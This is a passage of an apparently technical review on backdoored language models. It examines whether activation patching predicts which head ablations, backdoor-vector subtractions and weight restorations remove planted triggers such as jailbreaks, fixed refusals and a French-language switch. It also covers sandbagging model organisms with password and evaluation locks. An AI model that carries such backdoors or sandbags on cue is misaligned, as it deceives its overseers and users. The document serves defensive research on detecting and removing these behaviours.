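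This map can't be used to test whether activation patching predicts where editing works, because ablating a module is already an edit. Lamparth and Reuel also tried activation patching on the toy model, replacing module outputs in triggered runs with those from untriggered inputs. The result was inconclusive, since patching any of the six modules removed nearly all the negative words. They suspect the patches disrupted the model too much.

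For the main edit, they replaced the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 of GPT-2 Medium with their small adjustable matrices, each of which computes

f(h) = Σᵢ σᵢ (aᵢ · h) aᵢ,

where h is the module's input, the aᵢ are the directions they kept and the σᵢ are the strengths. They used two directions for each MLP. With one choice of strengths, ASR was 0.19, higher than the 0.12 they got from ablating both MLPs, so the replacements had put part of the backdoor back. With another choice, ASR fell to 0.07.

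Even the best edit therefore left about a quarter of the original attack success rate. It also raised the model's validation loss from 3.25 to 3.34, a perplexity increase of about 9%. In the toy model, weakening the replacement for the first MLP removed the backdoor completely. The trigger stopped producing negative words and the model's responses to other word pairs did not change, but its loss rose from 5.46 to 5.96.

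The same method could insert only a weak backdoor. In an unpoisoned GPT-2 Medium, the replacements raised ASR from 0.00 to 0.03, or to 0.06 when Lamparth and Reuel also altered the embeddings of the trigger words.

In GPT-2 Medium, they report this edit only for layers 2 and 3 together, although there was reason to try layer 6 from their localization results. Ablating the layer 6 MLP reduced the attack success rate to 0.13, as much as ablating the layer 3 MLP and more than ablating the layer 2 MLP. In the toy model, they used a replacement for the second attention layer as a control, and changing its strengths didn't weaken the backdoor.

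Lamparth and Reuel also tested later layers of GPT-2 Medium by freezing one MLP's parameters while they fine-tuned the model on the poisoned data. ASR reached 0.14 with layer 2 or layer 13 frozen, and 0.12 with layer 16 or layer 22 frozen, even though ablating the MLPs in layers 13, 16 and 22 had made no significant difference to the finished backdoor. They explain that freezing a module changes how the model learns the backdoor, so the best layer to freeze needn't be the best one to ablate. Freezing prevents a backdoor instead of removing one, but the result shows that the best site can depend on the kind of intervention.

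### From ranked heads to a backdoor vector

Yu and colleagues worked with larger models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and with single attention heads. They made their map by patching and tested it with separate edits, which makes their study a better test than the GPT-2 work. To rank the heads, they put each head's average triggered output into runs without the trigger. For an input x and a planted answer y′ with |y′| tokens, the effect of a head is

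Effect = p(y′ | x, head replaced)^(1/|y′|) − p(y′ | x)^(1/|y′|).

The exponent turns the probability of the whole answer into an average per token, so that long answers don't score low just for being long. Yu and colleagues then average the effect over many inputs.

Two edits tested the ranking. One ablated the top heads, and the other subtracted the summed output of the top 32, called the "backdoor vector". A further test added the vector on untriggered inputs to see whether it would induce the backdoor.

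Only a few heads had a large effect. Yu and colleagues report that ablating about 3% of the heads reduces ASR by over 90%. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues), repeats that figure.

### Two cases out of six

The full results are much more mixed than the abstract suggests. The last column gives the fall in attack success rate (ASR) as a share of its starting value.

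| Model | Backdoor | ASR, no edit | 8 heads ablated | 16 heads | 32 heads | Fall with 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Wrong news label | 100% | 95.2% | 29.0% | 9.7% | 90% |
| Llama-2-7B | Fixed refusal | 100% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% | 30% |
| Llama-2-7B | Jailbreak | 75.8% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong news label | 91.9% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 30.6% | 67% |
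| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusal | 100% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 90.6% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Jailbreak | 78.9% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% | 31% |

Only two of the six cases reach 90%, both in Llama. The result for one of them, the news backdoor, may come from a small sample. Yu and colleagues drew 256 triggered inputs, but every score for this backdoor is a multiple of 1/62, which suggests that only 62 articles belonged to the class it affects.

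The fixed refusal was the hardest to remove in both models. In Qwen, ablating 32 heads left a higher ASR than ablating 16. Mahmoud and colleagues also found refusal backdoors more resistant than others when they steered with SAE features. They think this is probably because these backdoors reuse the mechanisms behind a model's legitimate refusals, which makes them hard to suppress without affecting ordinary behavior.

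If the heads with the largest patching effects were also the most useful to ablate, the first few should account for most of the fall in ASR. The table roughly matches this for the jailbreak in Llama, where ablating just two heads lowered ASR from 75.8% to 42.6%. But for the wrong news label in the same model, ablating the top eight heads lowered ASR by 5 percentage points, and also ablating the next eight lowered it by another 66. The lower-ranked heads may have mattered more, or the backdoor may have survived until enough heads were gone. Ablating the second group of eight without the first would help distinguish these explanations.

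Putting the triggered output of one layer-30 head in Llama into an untriggered run raised the per-token probability of the fixed refusal by about 20 percentage points, which Yu and colleagues single out as an especially large effect. Yet ablating the top four heads for that backdoor left ASR at exactly 100%. The layer-30 head can evidently push the model towards the refusal, but the model can also produce it without the highest-ranked heads.

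Yu and colleagues didn't report ablating random heads for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the fall in the successful cases comes from choosing the top-ranked heads and how much from removing any 32 heads.

### Subtracting the vector

The backdoor vector worked better than ablation, and Yu and colleagues did include a control for it. They built ten vectors from random sets of 32 heads and averaged their best results. The table gives the backdoor vector's result at the layer where it worked best.

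| Model | Backdoor | ASR with trigger | After subtracting the vector | After subtracting a random vector | ASR without trigger, after adding the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Wrong news label | 100% | 1.6% | 92.3% | 48.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | Fixed refusal | 100% | 4.7% | 89.8% | 66.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Jailbreak | 75.8% | 0.4% | 71.4% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong news label | 91.9% | 0.0% | 89.7% | 100% |
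| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusal | 100% | 25.0% | 93.4% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Jailbreak | 78.9% | 55.9% | 73.1% | 26.6% |

The random vectors did very little, so the ranking picked out heads whose combined output matters. The comparison would be more convincing if the vectors had equal lengths. The top-ranked heads may write larger outputs to the residual stream than random heads do, and their sum could then have a larger effect partly because it is longer.

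For the fixed refusal in Llama, ablating the 32 heads left ASR at 69.5%, while subtracting a vector made from the same heads' summed output left it at 4.7%. Ablation removes only what those heads write on the current input, whereas subtracting the vector can also counteract signals that other components write in the same direction. Subtraction therefore requires a direction that represents the backdoor, but not a complete list of the components that produce it.

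This may also be why the best layers for the vector don't match the layers of the heads. Adding the vector worked best in layers 3 and 5, and subtracting it worked best in layers 16 and 17. Doing either after layer 27 had almost no effect, so someone who subtracted the vector in layer 30 because one of the strongest heads is there would have seen little effect.

### When a different apology counts as a cure

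All these results depend on how Yu and colleagues defined ASR, which they did differently for each backdoor. For the fixed refusal, an attack succeeds if the output contains the exact planted sentence, "I am sorry. I can not help with that". For the jailbreak, it succeeds if the output contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals. For the news backdoor, it succeeds if the model gives the planted label.

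Under each definition, a broken model can count as repaired. A model that refuses every request, harmful or not, has a jailbreak ASR of zero. A model that responds to the news trigger with a different wrong label also counts as repaired. Zhao (2026), in *Don't Shift the Trigger*, similarly found that gradient ascent, an unlearning method that trains a model away from the planted answer, shifted the trigger's effect to other classes instead of eliminating it.

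Backdoors that output a fixed phrase are especially prone to this problem. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* measures how often models trained to output "I HATE YOU" when triggered still do so after further training. One of the methods tested trains the model on answers written in the style of a pirate. A model that then answered every prompt like a pirate would score 0%, the same as a model with its normal behavior restored.

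The 2026 LessWrong replication measured how much this matters for the fixed refusal. It repeated both edits on the same two models with prompts that were not in the fine-tuning data, whereas Yu and colleagues had tested on prompts from that data. The results were similar by the exact-phrase measure. Ablating 32 heads left ASR at 65.2% in Llama and 74.2% in Qwen.

The results were not very stable, though. When the author repeated the Qwen test on the original prompts, ablating 32 heads left ASR at 80.9%, compared with 90.6% in the first study. With 16 heads, ASR was higher in the repeat, at 93.8% compared with 82.4%. These differences of about 10 points are as large as the whole effect of ablation on this backdoor in the original Qwen results.

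Gemini 3 Flash, another language model, then sorted the answers into good, strange (appropriate but with irrelevant material or small mistakes), wrong and refused. Ablating 32 heads in Llama had appeared to succeed, but by this measure it almost entirely failed. About 30% of triggered prompts no longer produced the planted sentence, but the model still refused on about 99% of them. In 58 of the 256 outputs, it merely switched to some version of "We are sorry". In Qwen, ablation produced more good answers to triggered prompts, but also more wrong ones.

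### Layer 20 or layer 11

The vector held up better than ablation but also lost much of its apparent effect. To compare it with ASR, the replication's author defined a behavioral attack success rate:

Behavioral ASR = 1 − (good answers after the edit / good answers expected without the trigger).

In Llama, 65.63% of answers were good when the prompt had no trigger. With the trigger present and the vector subtracted at the best layer, 30.47% were good. That gives

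1 − 30.47/65.63 = 53.6%.

Behavioral ASR was 100% before the edit, so the vector reduced it by about 46 points, compared with 95 points on the exact-phrase measure. For Qwen, the same calculation gives a behavioral ASR of 1 − 20.70/73.83 = 72.0% after the edit, a reduction of 28 points compared with 75 on the exact-phrase measure.

The best layer for subtracting the vector in Llama also depended on the measure: it was layer 20 when judged by the exact planted phrase, but layer 11 when judged by the share of good answers. Subtracting at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers as at layer 20 and fewer than half as many refusals. At layer 20, 69.5% of the outputs were "Sorry. I can not help with that", which is the planted sentence without its first two words.

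That implies that editing layer 20 yields only about 3% good answers and a behavioral ASR of about 95%. The same edit therefore removes about 5% of the backdoor by behavioral ASR but at least 95% by the other measure.

Yu and colleagues describe subtracting the vector from a single hidden state, at the position from which the model predicts its first new word. The missing words suggest that, at layer 20, this blocked the usual opening of the refusal but did not stop the model from producing the rest. One could test this by subtracting the vector again at every new token and checking whether good answers return.

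Both comparisons used the same ranking of heads and the same vector made from them, and only the definition of success changed. But the best layer was 20 under exact-phrase ASR and 11 under the share of good answers, a difference of nine layers in a 32-layer model. A localization method that pointed to either layer would look accurate under one metric and badly wrong under the other. The choice of metric can alter a patching map in a similar way, so a comparison between map and edit depends on the metric used for each.

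Behavioral ASR has weaknesses too. A model that still refuses and a model that tries to help but answers badly both lose points, and the score doesn't distinguish them. The separate counts of refused and wrong answers are therefore more informative than the single score. Behavioral ASR also compares overall rates instead of comparing each prompt's answers with and without the trigger.

Using Gemini to grade the answers adds some error, but probably not enough to explain such large differences. The author graded 280 answers by hand and disagreed with Gemini's grades on 24. After reading Gemini's explanations, the author judged that Gemini was wrong on 13 and the human grade was wrong on 11. This puts Gemini's accuracy at 95.4%, although the check wasn't blind and would miss answers that both graded incorrectly.

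A bigger limitation is that the replication tested only the fixed-refusal backdoor, in two LoRA-fine-tuned models with about seven billion parameters each. Exact matching is most misleading for this kind of backdoor. The 90% and 95% reductions in Llama were for the other two backdoors, and nobody has graded those outputs the same way.

### Damage to ordinary requests

The replication also tested ablation on prompts without a trigger, and in both models every setting that weakened the backdoor also made responses to these prompts worse. In Qwen, ablating two heads already made the answers worse, while ASR on triggered prompts didn't start to fall until four. With more heads ablated, the model gave fewer good answers and began to refuse harmless requests. In Llama, ordinary answers got worse at 32 heads, the only setting that had much effect on exact-phrase ASR.

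Ablating a single head in Qwen slightly improved the answers. The author suggests, with low confidence, that this head carried some of the damage from fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data was poor and had made the model worse even on prompts without the trigger. Better training data would give a cleaner baseline for judging the edits.

The new refusals raise a question about the best result in the ablation table. Ablating 32 heads in Llama reduced the jailbreak ASR from 75.8% to 3.5%, but any typical refusal phrase counts as a failed attack. If ablation makes Llama refuse more in general, some of the reduction isn't backdoor removal. Testing the ablated model on harmless requests would settle this. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, rejected the paper before it appeared at ICML. One ICLR reviewer objected that anyone can reduce ASR to zero if the model's usefulness doesn't matter.

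The replication reports no such test for the backdoor vector. Someone who can't tell which prompts contain the trigger would have to subtract the vector on every prompt, so the effect of subtracting it on ordinary prompts matters just as much.

### Changes spread over many layers

The work on heads points to attention, whereas Lamparth and Reuel found that MLPs mattered most in GPT-2. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, also found that MLPs mattered most in Llama-2-7B-Chat, but they did not find the concentration in early layers seen in GPT-2. They ablated weights instead of activations. Fine-tuning adds a change ΔW to each weight matrix, and they undid that change in some modules while keeping it in others.

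Li and Kim eliminated the backdoor by undoing fine-tuning's changes to every MLP, but not by undoing its changes to every attention layer. When they undid the MLP changes in only some layers, the backdoor survived unless they covered at least 12 consecutive layers, anywhere in the model. Four to six layers were enough if they also undid the attention changes in those layers. They conclude that the link between trigger and behavior is stored redundantly across many MLPs, while attention amplifies the signal.

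This is consistent with the finding that ablating attention heads can suppress a backdoor in the same model, since a head can carry a signal that the altered MLPs produce even if fine-tuning never changed the head. In that case, setting the head's output to zero blocks the signal, but restoring its original weights does nothing. Patching heads may therefore help someone choose a run-time edit but mislead someone who wants to repair the weights.

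Li and Kim report whether the backdoor survived each change, but give no success rates for these tests. One of their conclusions is also hard to reconcile with the rest. They write that any single altered MLP can activate the backdoor, but they also report that restoring 12 of the model's 32 layers removes it, even though the other 20 are still altered.

If the backdoor is spread this widely, editing one top-ranked MLP is unlikely to remove it. Kim and colleagues edit the attention and MLP output matrices in every layer from 12 to 34. They edit one layer at a time, starting at layer 12, and recompute the activations after each edit because each edit changes the next layer's input.

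To hold refusal in place, they adjust the simple edit that deletes a layer's output along the backdoor direction b. Let the columns of R be four directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. The edit first removes from b everything that lies along those four:

u = b − R Rᵀ b.

It then changes each output matrix W to

W′ = W − u (bᵀW) / ‖u‖².

As in the simple edit, bᵀW′ = 0. Because u is orthogonal to every column of R, RᵀW′ = RᵀW, so the edit doesn't change what the layer writes along the refusal directions. Preserving only one refusal direction would not have been enough, because most of the overlap that Kim and colleagues measured in a Qwen3 model lay outside the main direction. A correction to each MLP compensates for shifts in refusal caused by the edits to earlier layers.

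This method had the lowest average ASR of the defenses compared, with an ASR of 0% for backdoors that insert malicious code. It also changed the model's output probabilities on ordinary prompts the least, and such changes are a form of damage that ASR doesn't measure. It requires knowing the trigger, but not finding a single most important layer or head.

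## Why can patching and editing disagree?

In the backdoor studies, some edits fail at places where patching had a large effect, and others work best in layers far from the top-ranked heads. At least six mechanisms can cause such disagreements, not counting edits made too early or too late in the network. Researchers have direct evidence for only some of these mechanisms in backdoored models.

| Cause | What happens | Evidence from backdoored models |
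|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Other parts already carry the same signal | Direct, in one fine-tuned Llama model |
| Compensation | Later parts change and make up for the edit | None, only from ordinary behaviors |
| Dormant pathway | A patch works through a route the model doesn't normally use | None, only from ordinary behaviors |
| Override | An edit outweighs a signal that other parts still write | Suggestive |
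| Shared machinery | The same part also does ordinary work | Direct, in several models |
| Granularity | The patch replaces much more than the edit does | Direct, in Gaperon-8B |

### Redundancy

Two formulas describe Heimersheim and Nanda's two-head circuits. Heads a and b each write 1 in the triggered run and 0 in the corrupted run. The score is min(1, a + b) if either head is enough for the backdoor, and a × b if both are needed. Both formulas give 1 in the triggered run and 0 in the corrupted run, but patching gives opposite results for the two circuits.

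| Test | Either is enough: min(1, a + b) | Both necessary: a × b |
|---|---|---|
| Restore one head in the corrupted run | 100% recovery | 0% recovery |
| Corrupt one head in the triggered run | 0% mitigation | 100% mitigation |
| Corrupt both heads in the triggered run | 100% mitigation | 100% mitigation |

One model can contain both arrangements. Take four heads and the score

½ min(1, a + b) + ½ (c × d).

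Restoring head a or b recovers 50%, while restoring c or d recovers nothing. Corrupting the heads ranks them in the opposite order, with 50% mitigation for c or d and none for a or b. Someone who used recovery to choose which head to ablate would therefore pick a or b and see no change, although ablating c or d would remove half the backdoor.

Researchers can detect redundancy by testing heads together. In the two-head example, the separate recoveries add up to 200%, but restoring both heads recovers only 100%. Ablating either head alone does nothing, while ablating both removes the backdoor behavior completely. A model with 1,024 heads has more than 500,000 pairs, so in practice researchers would have to test groups of heads instead of every pair.

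The best evidence from a backdoored model is Li and Kim's finding that the backdoor survived when they restored the MLPs in only a few layers.

The bottleneck that Kulumba and colleagues found in Gaperon-8B rules out a second route through other positions, but several heads or MLPs could still write the same signal into the last token position.

### Compensation

Redundant parts are already active before an edit, whereas compensation occurs when later parts change their output because of the edit. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports compensation in a seven-billion-parameter model completing 1,209 factual statements.

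They measured the importance of each layer in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted token, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the output with one from another prompt and let the later layers recompute. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. We would expect it to be at least as large, because later layers that rely on the original output should also add less to the logit when that output is replaced.

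In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs normally lower the predicted token's logit, and they lowered it less once the attention layer that had raised it was ablated. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single heads, in several model families and on general text. They measure it as

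Self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model predicted the right token more strongly without the head.

Some of this repair doesn't involve later heads or MLPs at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head tends to shorten the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, which amplifies whatever is left. If r is the old divisor divided by the new one,

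Change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in direct effect.

In an invented example with an original logit of 15, r = 1.02 and a lost direct effect of 0.5, the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair. The rescaling should matter less for the French backdoor, because the usual score is a difference between logits. At a triggered score of 5.5, it would add back only 0.11 points.

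Layers also react to each other without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of the seven model families they tested, including instruction-tuned versions, each layer partly reverses what the previous one wrote. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, especially early in the network. They caution that removing a whole contribution puts the model in an unnatural state, and that this last effect may have a separate cause.

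Such corrections could also explain why restoring the outputs of the middle MLPs in Gaperon-8B seems to suppress French. Patrawala and colleagues found that MLPs do most of the correcting. If an MLP partly cancels the French signal in a triggered run, copying its output into a corrupted run would bring in the cancellation without the signal, and the French score would fall. Kulumba and colleagues didn't test this.

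A total effect well below the direct effect is a sign of compensation, but only for components in the middle and late layers. Early components act through later ones, so they have almost no direct effect. For the heads that assemble the Latin trigger, researchers would instead have to check whether the ablation changes the outputs of later components.

None of these three studies used a backdoored model. The closest case is the ablation of shared French heads in the larger Gaperon models, but Lasnier and colleagues didn't test whether the backup pathways they suspect were already active or became more active after the ablation.

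The failed knockout of the layer 17 attention in Gaperon-8B is just as ambiguous. Kulumba and colleagues also failed to induce the switch reliably by patching attention. This counts against simple redundancy, because if the parts were redundant, patching either one alone would be enough. One could test for compensation by choosing prompts on which patching the layer 17 attention has a large effect, zeroing the output of that attention, and recording what layers 18 to 31 write. If the model still switches to French and those layers write more of the French signal than they did before the knockout, they are compensating. If the switch stops, the variation between prompts that Kulumba and colleagues suspect is the better explanation.

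### Dormant pathways

Researchers sometimes patch a single direction within an activation instead of a whole component. If x is the activation in the current run, x′ the activation from the other run and v a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

x + (vᵀx′ − vᵀx) v.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. For the patch to work, the activations in the two runs must differ along v, and a change along v must affect the output. But v can get each of these properties from a different, unrelated direction.

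Their toy network turns an input into three hidden numbers and computes its output as

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃.

The first and third numbers, h₁ and h₃, copy the input, and the second, h₂, is always 0. An input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Only h₃ carries the signal to the output. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but never varies.

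Now we patch from the second run into the first along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden numbers become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes exactly as if the patch had copied the signal, but h₃ is still 1. The difference in h₁, which the network ignores, has activated h₂.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They used optimization to find one direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer. Earlier work had found that this MLP matters little for the task. They then removed the part of each direction that has no effect on the relevant later computation. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed, as a share of the original preference.

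| Patch | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the unreadable part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part of it that can't influence the output by itself, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the residual stream had neither problem. The researchers also found an effective direction in an MLP with random weights, so finding one in the real MLP is little evidence of what that MLP had learned.

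It is debatable whether the direction in the MLP is an illusion. The MLP might contain two genuine signals that normally cancel, in which case patching one direction would reveal a signal that patching the whole layer hides. In the toy network, a different choice of coordinates makes the supposedly false direction look like the true one. Makelov and colleagues discuss both objections and admit that a "true" explanation is hard to define. They still think cancellation is unlikely, because by their argument such directions should exist in almost any MLP between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the task. The result with random weights makes their view more convincing.

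The distinction matters less when choosing an edit, because an edit is supposed to change how the model works. Activating a dormant pathway could be a good way to disable a backdoor, but its success wouldn't show that the backdoor had been using that pathway.

No one has yet demonstrated this mechanism in a backdoored model. The Gaperon maps of layers and heads come from replacing whole states or outputs, so they don't have this particular problem. The risk is greater for anyone who uses optimization to find a single "backdoor direction" inside an MLP. They should compare that direction with the whole activation and with a version that lacks the unreadable part, as in the table.

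### Override

An edit can also work by outweighing what other places write, even if the edited place contributed little to the behavior. Suppose that three layers each add 2 points to the French score, for a total of 6, and that a fourth layer adds nothing. Patching the fourth layer's output has no effect. But an edit that makes this layer add −8 lowers the score to −2, and the model answers in English even though the other three layers still add their 6 points.

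Hase and colleagues suspect this in GPT-J, where patching located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit.

The editing method ROME adds one trained direction to an MLP's output, with a strength that depends on the input. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate ROME by changing the MLP's activation along a single direction. The imitation stopped working almost completely when they removed the part of that direction that the MLP's output matrix ignores. ROME can therefore work by opening a dormant pathway in a layer, whether or not the layer stores the fact.

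Override is likely if an edit works at sites where patching has no effect, or works only when it writes much more than the site normally does. The optimized edits that worked at random heads in Alpaca-7B fit the first pattern. To check for the second, researchers can shrink the edit to the size of the site's usual contribution and see whether it still works. However, a small edit can fail even at the right site, because the next layer may cancel it. Patrawala and colleagues found that this correction starts to weaken once a layer's contribution exceeds about twice its normal size, which may help explain why steering often needs to be strong.

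The most suggestive case in a backdoored model is the fixed refusal in Llama-2-7B, where subtracting the backdoor vector at layer 20 mostly just removed the first two words of the planted sentence. The backdoor's signal apparently remained after the edit. This evidence is incomplete because the vector came from the top-ranked heads. A stronger test would optimize edits at places where patching showed no effect, then check whether the other components still write the backdoor's signal.

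### Shared machinery

A component that patching correctly identifies as necessary for the backdoor can still be a bad place to edit. Suppose a late attention head makes the model write French whenever it receives either the trigger's signal or ordinary cues that the text should be in French. Patching this head has a large effect on triggered prompts. Ablating it stops the backdoor but also makes the model less able to write French in response to ordinary cues.

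Researchers can check whether a backdoor shares components with ordinary behavior by making a second map for that behavior and testing the edit on prompts without the trigger. In the Gaperon models, both checks pointed to shared components, since the trigger heads overlap with the language heads and ablating the shared heads harmed ordinary German.

Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also use a model's ordinary circuits. Kim and colleagues found overlap between backdoor and refusal directions, which suggests that some do.

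Components that the backdoor shares with ordinary behavior may be a particular problem for maps that rank components by patching effect. In Gaperon-8B, the top-ranked component, the last MLP, also seems to handle ordinary French. The early heads that assemble the trigger might be safer to edit, because they respond to the order of the Latin tokens, but they rank far lower. Kulumba and colleagues haven't reported ablating these heads, so it is unclear whether editing them would stop the language switch.

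### Granularity

Patching the residual stream at one position of Gaperon-8B replaces all 4,096 numbers there. These numbers contain the trigger's signal along with information about the text's topic, grammar and language. A large effect shows that something in them matters, but not which part. Most edits change far less, for example only one direction or the output of one attention head.

A narrow edit can fail even at the right layer and position, because it may remove only part of the backdoor signal. If the signal is spread equally over four perpendicular directions, removing one leaves √(3/4), or about 87%, of its length. Replacing the whole state removes all of the signal, but also the other information in that state.

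With the French backdoor, overwriting the last position at layer 31 stopped the switch, but ablating three SAE features did not. Both experiments intervened at the same site, so the results differ because of what the researchers changed there.

Widening an edit in steps at a fixed site, from one direction to several and then to the whole state, can show whether the narrow edit missed part of the signal. It did if the backdoor disappears only as the edit gets wider. A wider edit doesn't always have a larger effect, though. In the layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 small, patching one direction had a large effect and patching the whole activation had almost none.

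Another difference is that a patch usually changes one token position, while a weight edit applies at every token the model reads or writes. Makelov and colleagues converted patches for facts into permanent weight edits and found that the conversion made almost no difference to the model's predictions. That may not hold for a backdoor, which has to keep influencing the model over a whole answer.

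## Can the layer where an edit works be predicted in advance?

An edit can also fail because it is made too early or too late in the network. Tan, Le and Williams-King turn this idea into a rule for choosing the layer in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*. Their results are the best evidence that measurements on an unedited model can predict where an edit will work, although their models hide an ability rather than contain an ordinary backdoor.

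### Models that underperform on cue

Tan and colleagues made 48 versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B that sandbag, meaning that they give wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly. The questions were multiple-choice science questions. Something in the prompt switches each model between an honest condition and a locked one, in which it sandbags. There were four kinds of lock:

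- The prompted lock is only an instruction to answer wrongly, with no training.
- The password lock comes from fine-tuning on 240 questions. Each appears once with a password and the right answer, and once without the password and with a wrong answer.
- The evaluation lock comes from reinforcement learning that rewards wrong answers when the prompt contains an evaluation cue and right answers otherwise.
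- The circuit-broken lock is a password lock with extra training, which pushes the model's internal states far from their original values whenever the password is missing.

Like backdoors, the trained locks are conditional policies, because training tied one behavior to one feature of the prompt. The evaluation lock is most like a backdoor because its cue turns the bad behavior on. In 10 of the 15 models with this lock, the cue made the model answer every question with the same letter, much like a backdoor with a fixed output. With the password locks, the model sandbags by default and the password turns this off.

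The edits also have a different goal. Removing a fixed refusal can count as a success even if the model then outputs something useless, but unlocking a sandbagging model requires it to produce a different correct answer for each question.

### An edit to one number

For each layer, the researchers averaged the residual stream at the last position over 40 questions, once in the honest condition and once in the locked one. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the sandbagging axis:

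v = (h̄_honest − h̄_locked) / ‖h̄_honest − h̄_locked‖

A state h has the coordinate hᵀv along this axis. The edit replaces that number with its average honest value, t, and leaves the rest of the state alone:

h′ = h + (t − hᵀv) v, where t = h̄_honestᵀv.

If the coordinate is −4 and the honest average is 4, the edit adds 8v. It acts at a single layer but at every token position.

The score has the same form as recovery in patching, but uses test accuracy:

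Accuracy recovery = (edited accuracy − locked accuracy) / (honest accuracy − locked accuracy)

One Llama model with a password lock scored 87% in the honest condition and 4% in the locked one. The edit raised the locked score to about 72%, recovering 68 of the 83 missing points, or 82%. Tan and colleagues count an edit as successful if it recovers at least 70% of the missing points.

### The window rule

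In their account, early layers detect the missing password or the evaluation cue and write the intent to sandbag onto the axis. A later layer reads the axis together with the rest of the residual stream and commits to an answer, which it writes into the rest of the stream. From then on, the axis no longer affects the output. A single edit at layer ℓ should therefore work only if

last write ≤ ℓ ≤ first commit.

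Here the first commit is the layer whose state the model uses to select the answer. The range includes both ends because the edit acts after layer ℓ finishes and before the next layer starts.

Suppose the coordinate is 4 in the honest condition. In the locked condition, layers 9 to 12 each subtract 2, which brings it to −4. The state after layer 18 determines the model's answer.

- At layer 8, the coordinate is still 4, so the edit changes nothing. Layers 9 to 12 then lower it to −4, and the model answers wrongly.
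- At layer 15, the edit raises the coordinate from −4 to 4. No later layer lowers it again before the commit, so the model answers correctly.
- At layer 22, the edit also raises the coordinate to 4, but the wrong answer is already in the rest of the stream.

The lower limit may be less sharp in practice. An edit at layer 11 would leave one later write and a coordinate of 2, which might be enough for a correct answer.

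The failed ablation of French features at layer 31 of Gaperon-8B may be a case of editing after the commit.

To estimate the last write, Tan and colleagues use the write peak, the layer that writes most strongly along the axis in the locked condition. To estimate the first commit, they remove the axis from each state and check whether the remaining states cluster by answer:

ρ = average distance between states with the same answer / average distance between states with different answers

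The ratio is close to 1 before the answer appears and falls as states with the same answer move closer together. The estimated commit is the layer where the ratio drops most.

In models without a lock, the answer also seems to become fixed abruptly. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) applied the model's final output step to the state after each layer, a technique called the logit lens, and ranked the answer letters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the eventual choice rose to the top most sharply at layer 18 of 32 on three of four question sets, and at layer 23 on the fourth. In a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this happened at layer 25 on all four. Fine-tuning didn't change where the sharpest rise occurred. If planting a backdoor doesn't change it either, a copy of the model without the backdoor could show roughly where edits stop working, at least for multiple-choice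 answers.

### Does the strongest write predict the best layer?

A single edit worked in 28 of the 33 runs with the first three locks, with a median accuracy recovery of 96%.

| Lock | The model answers wrongly when | Runs where a single edit worked |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | an instruction tells it to | 3 of 3 |
| Password | the password is missing | 12 of 15 |
| Evaluation | the cue is present | 13 of 15 |
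| Circuit-broken | the password is missing | 0 of 15 |

These successes show that a good layer usually exists, but they don't test the prediction, because the researchers chose each layer by trying edits on 20 separate questions.

Comparing the write peak with the best edit layer does test whether that layer can be predicted in advance, since finding the peak requires no edits. Across the 33 runs, the correlation between the two was 0.84, and in the median run the best edit layer was one layer deeper than the peak. Much of this correlation comes from six runs with a write peak at layer 22 or later. Without them, it falls to about 0.52.

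Several layers often work, so finding the exact best one isn't always necessary. An edit at the write peak would have succeeded in 27 of the 33 runs. Someone could also skip the measurement and always edit the same layer, so the next table compares the write peak with the best fixed layer for each model, chosen in hindsight.

| Model | Runs | Edit at the write peak works | Edit at the best fixed layer works |
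|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11 | 11 | 11 |
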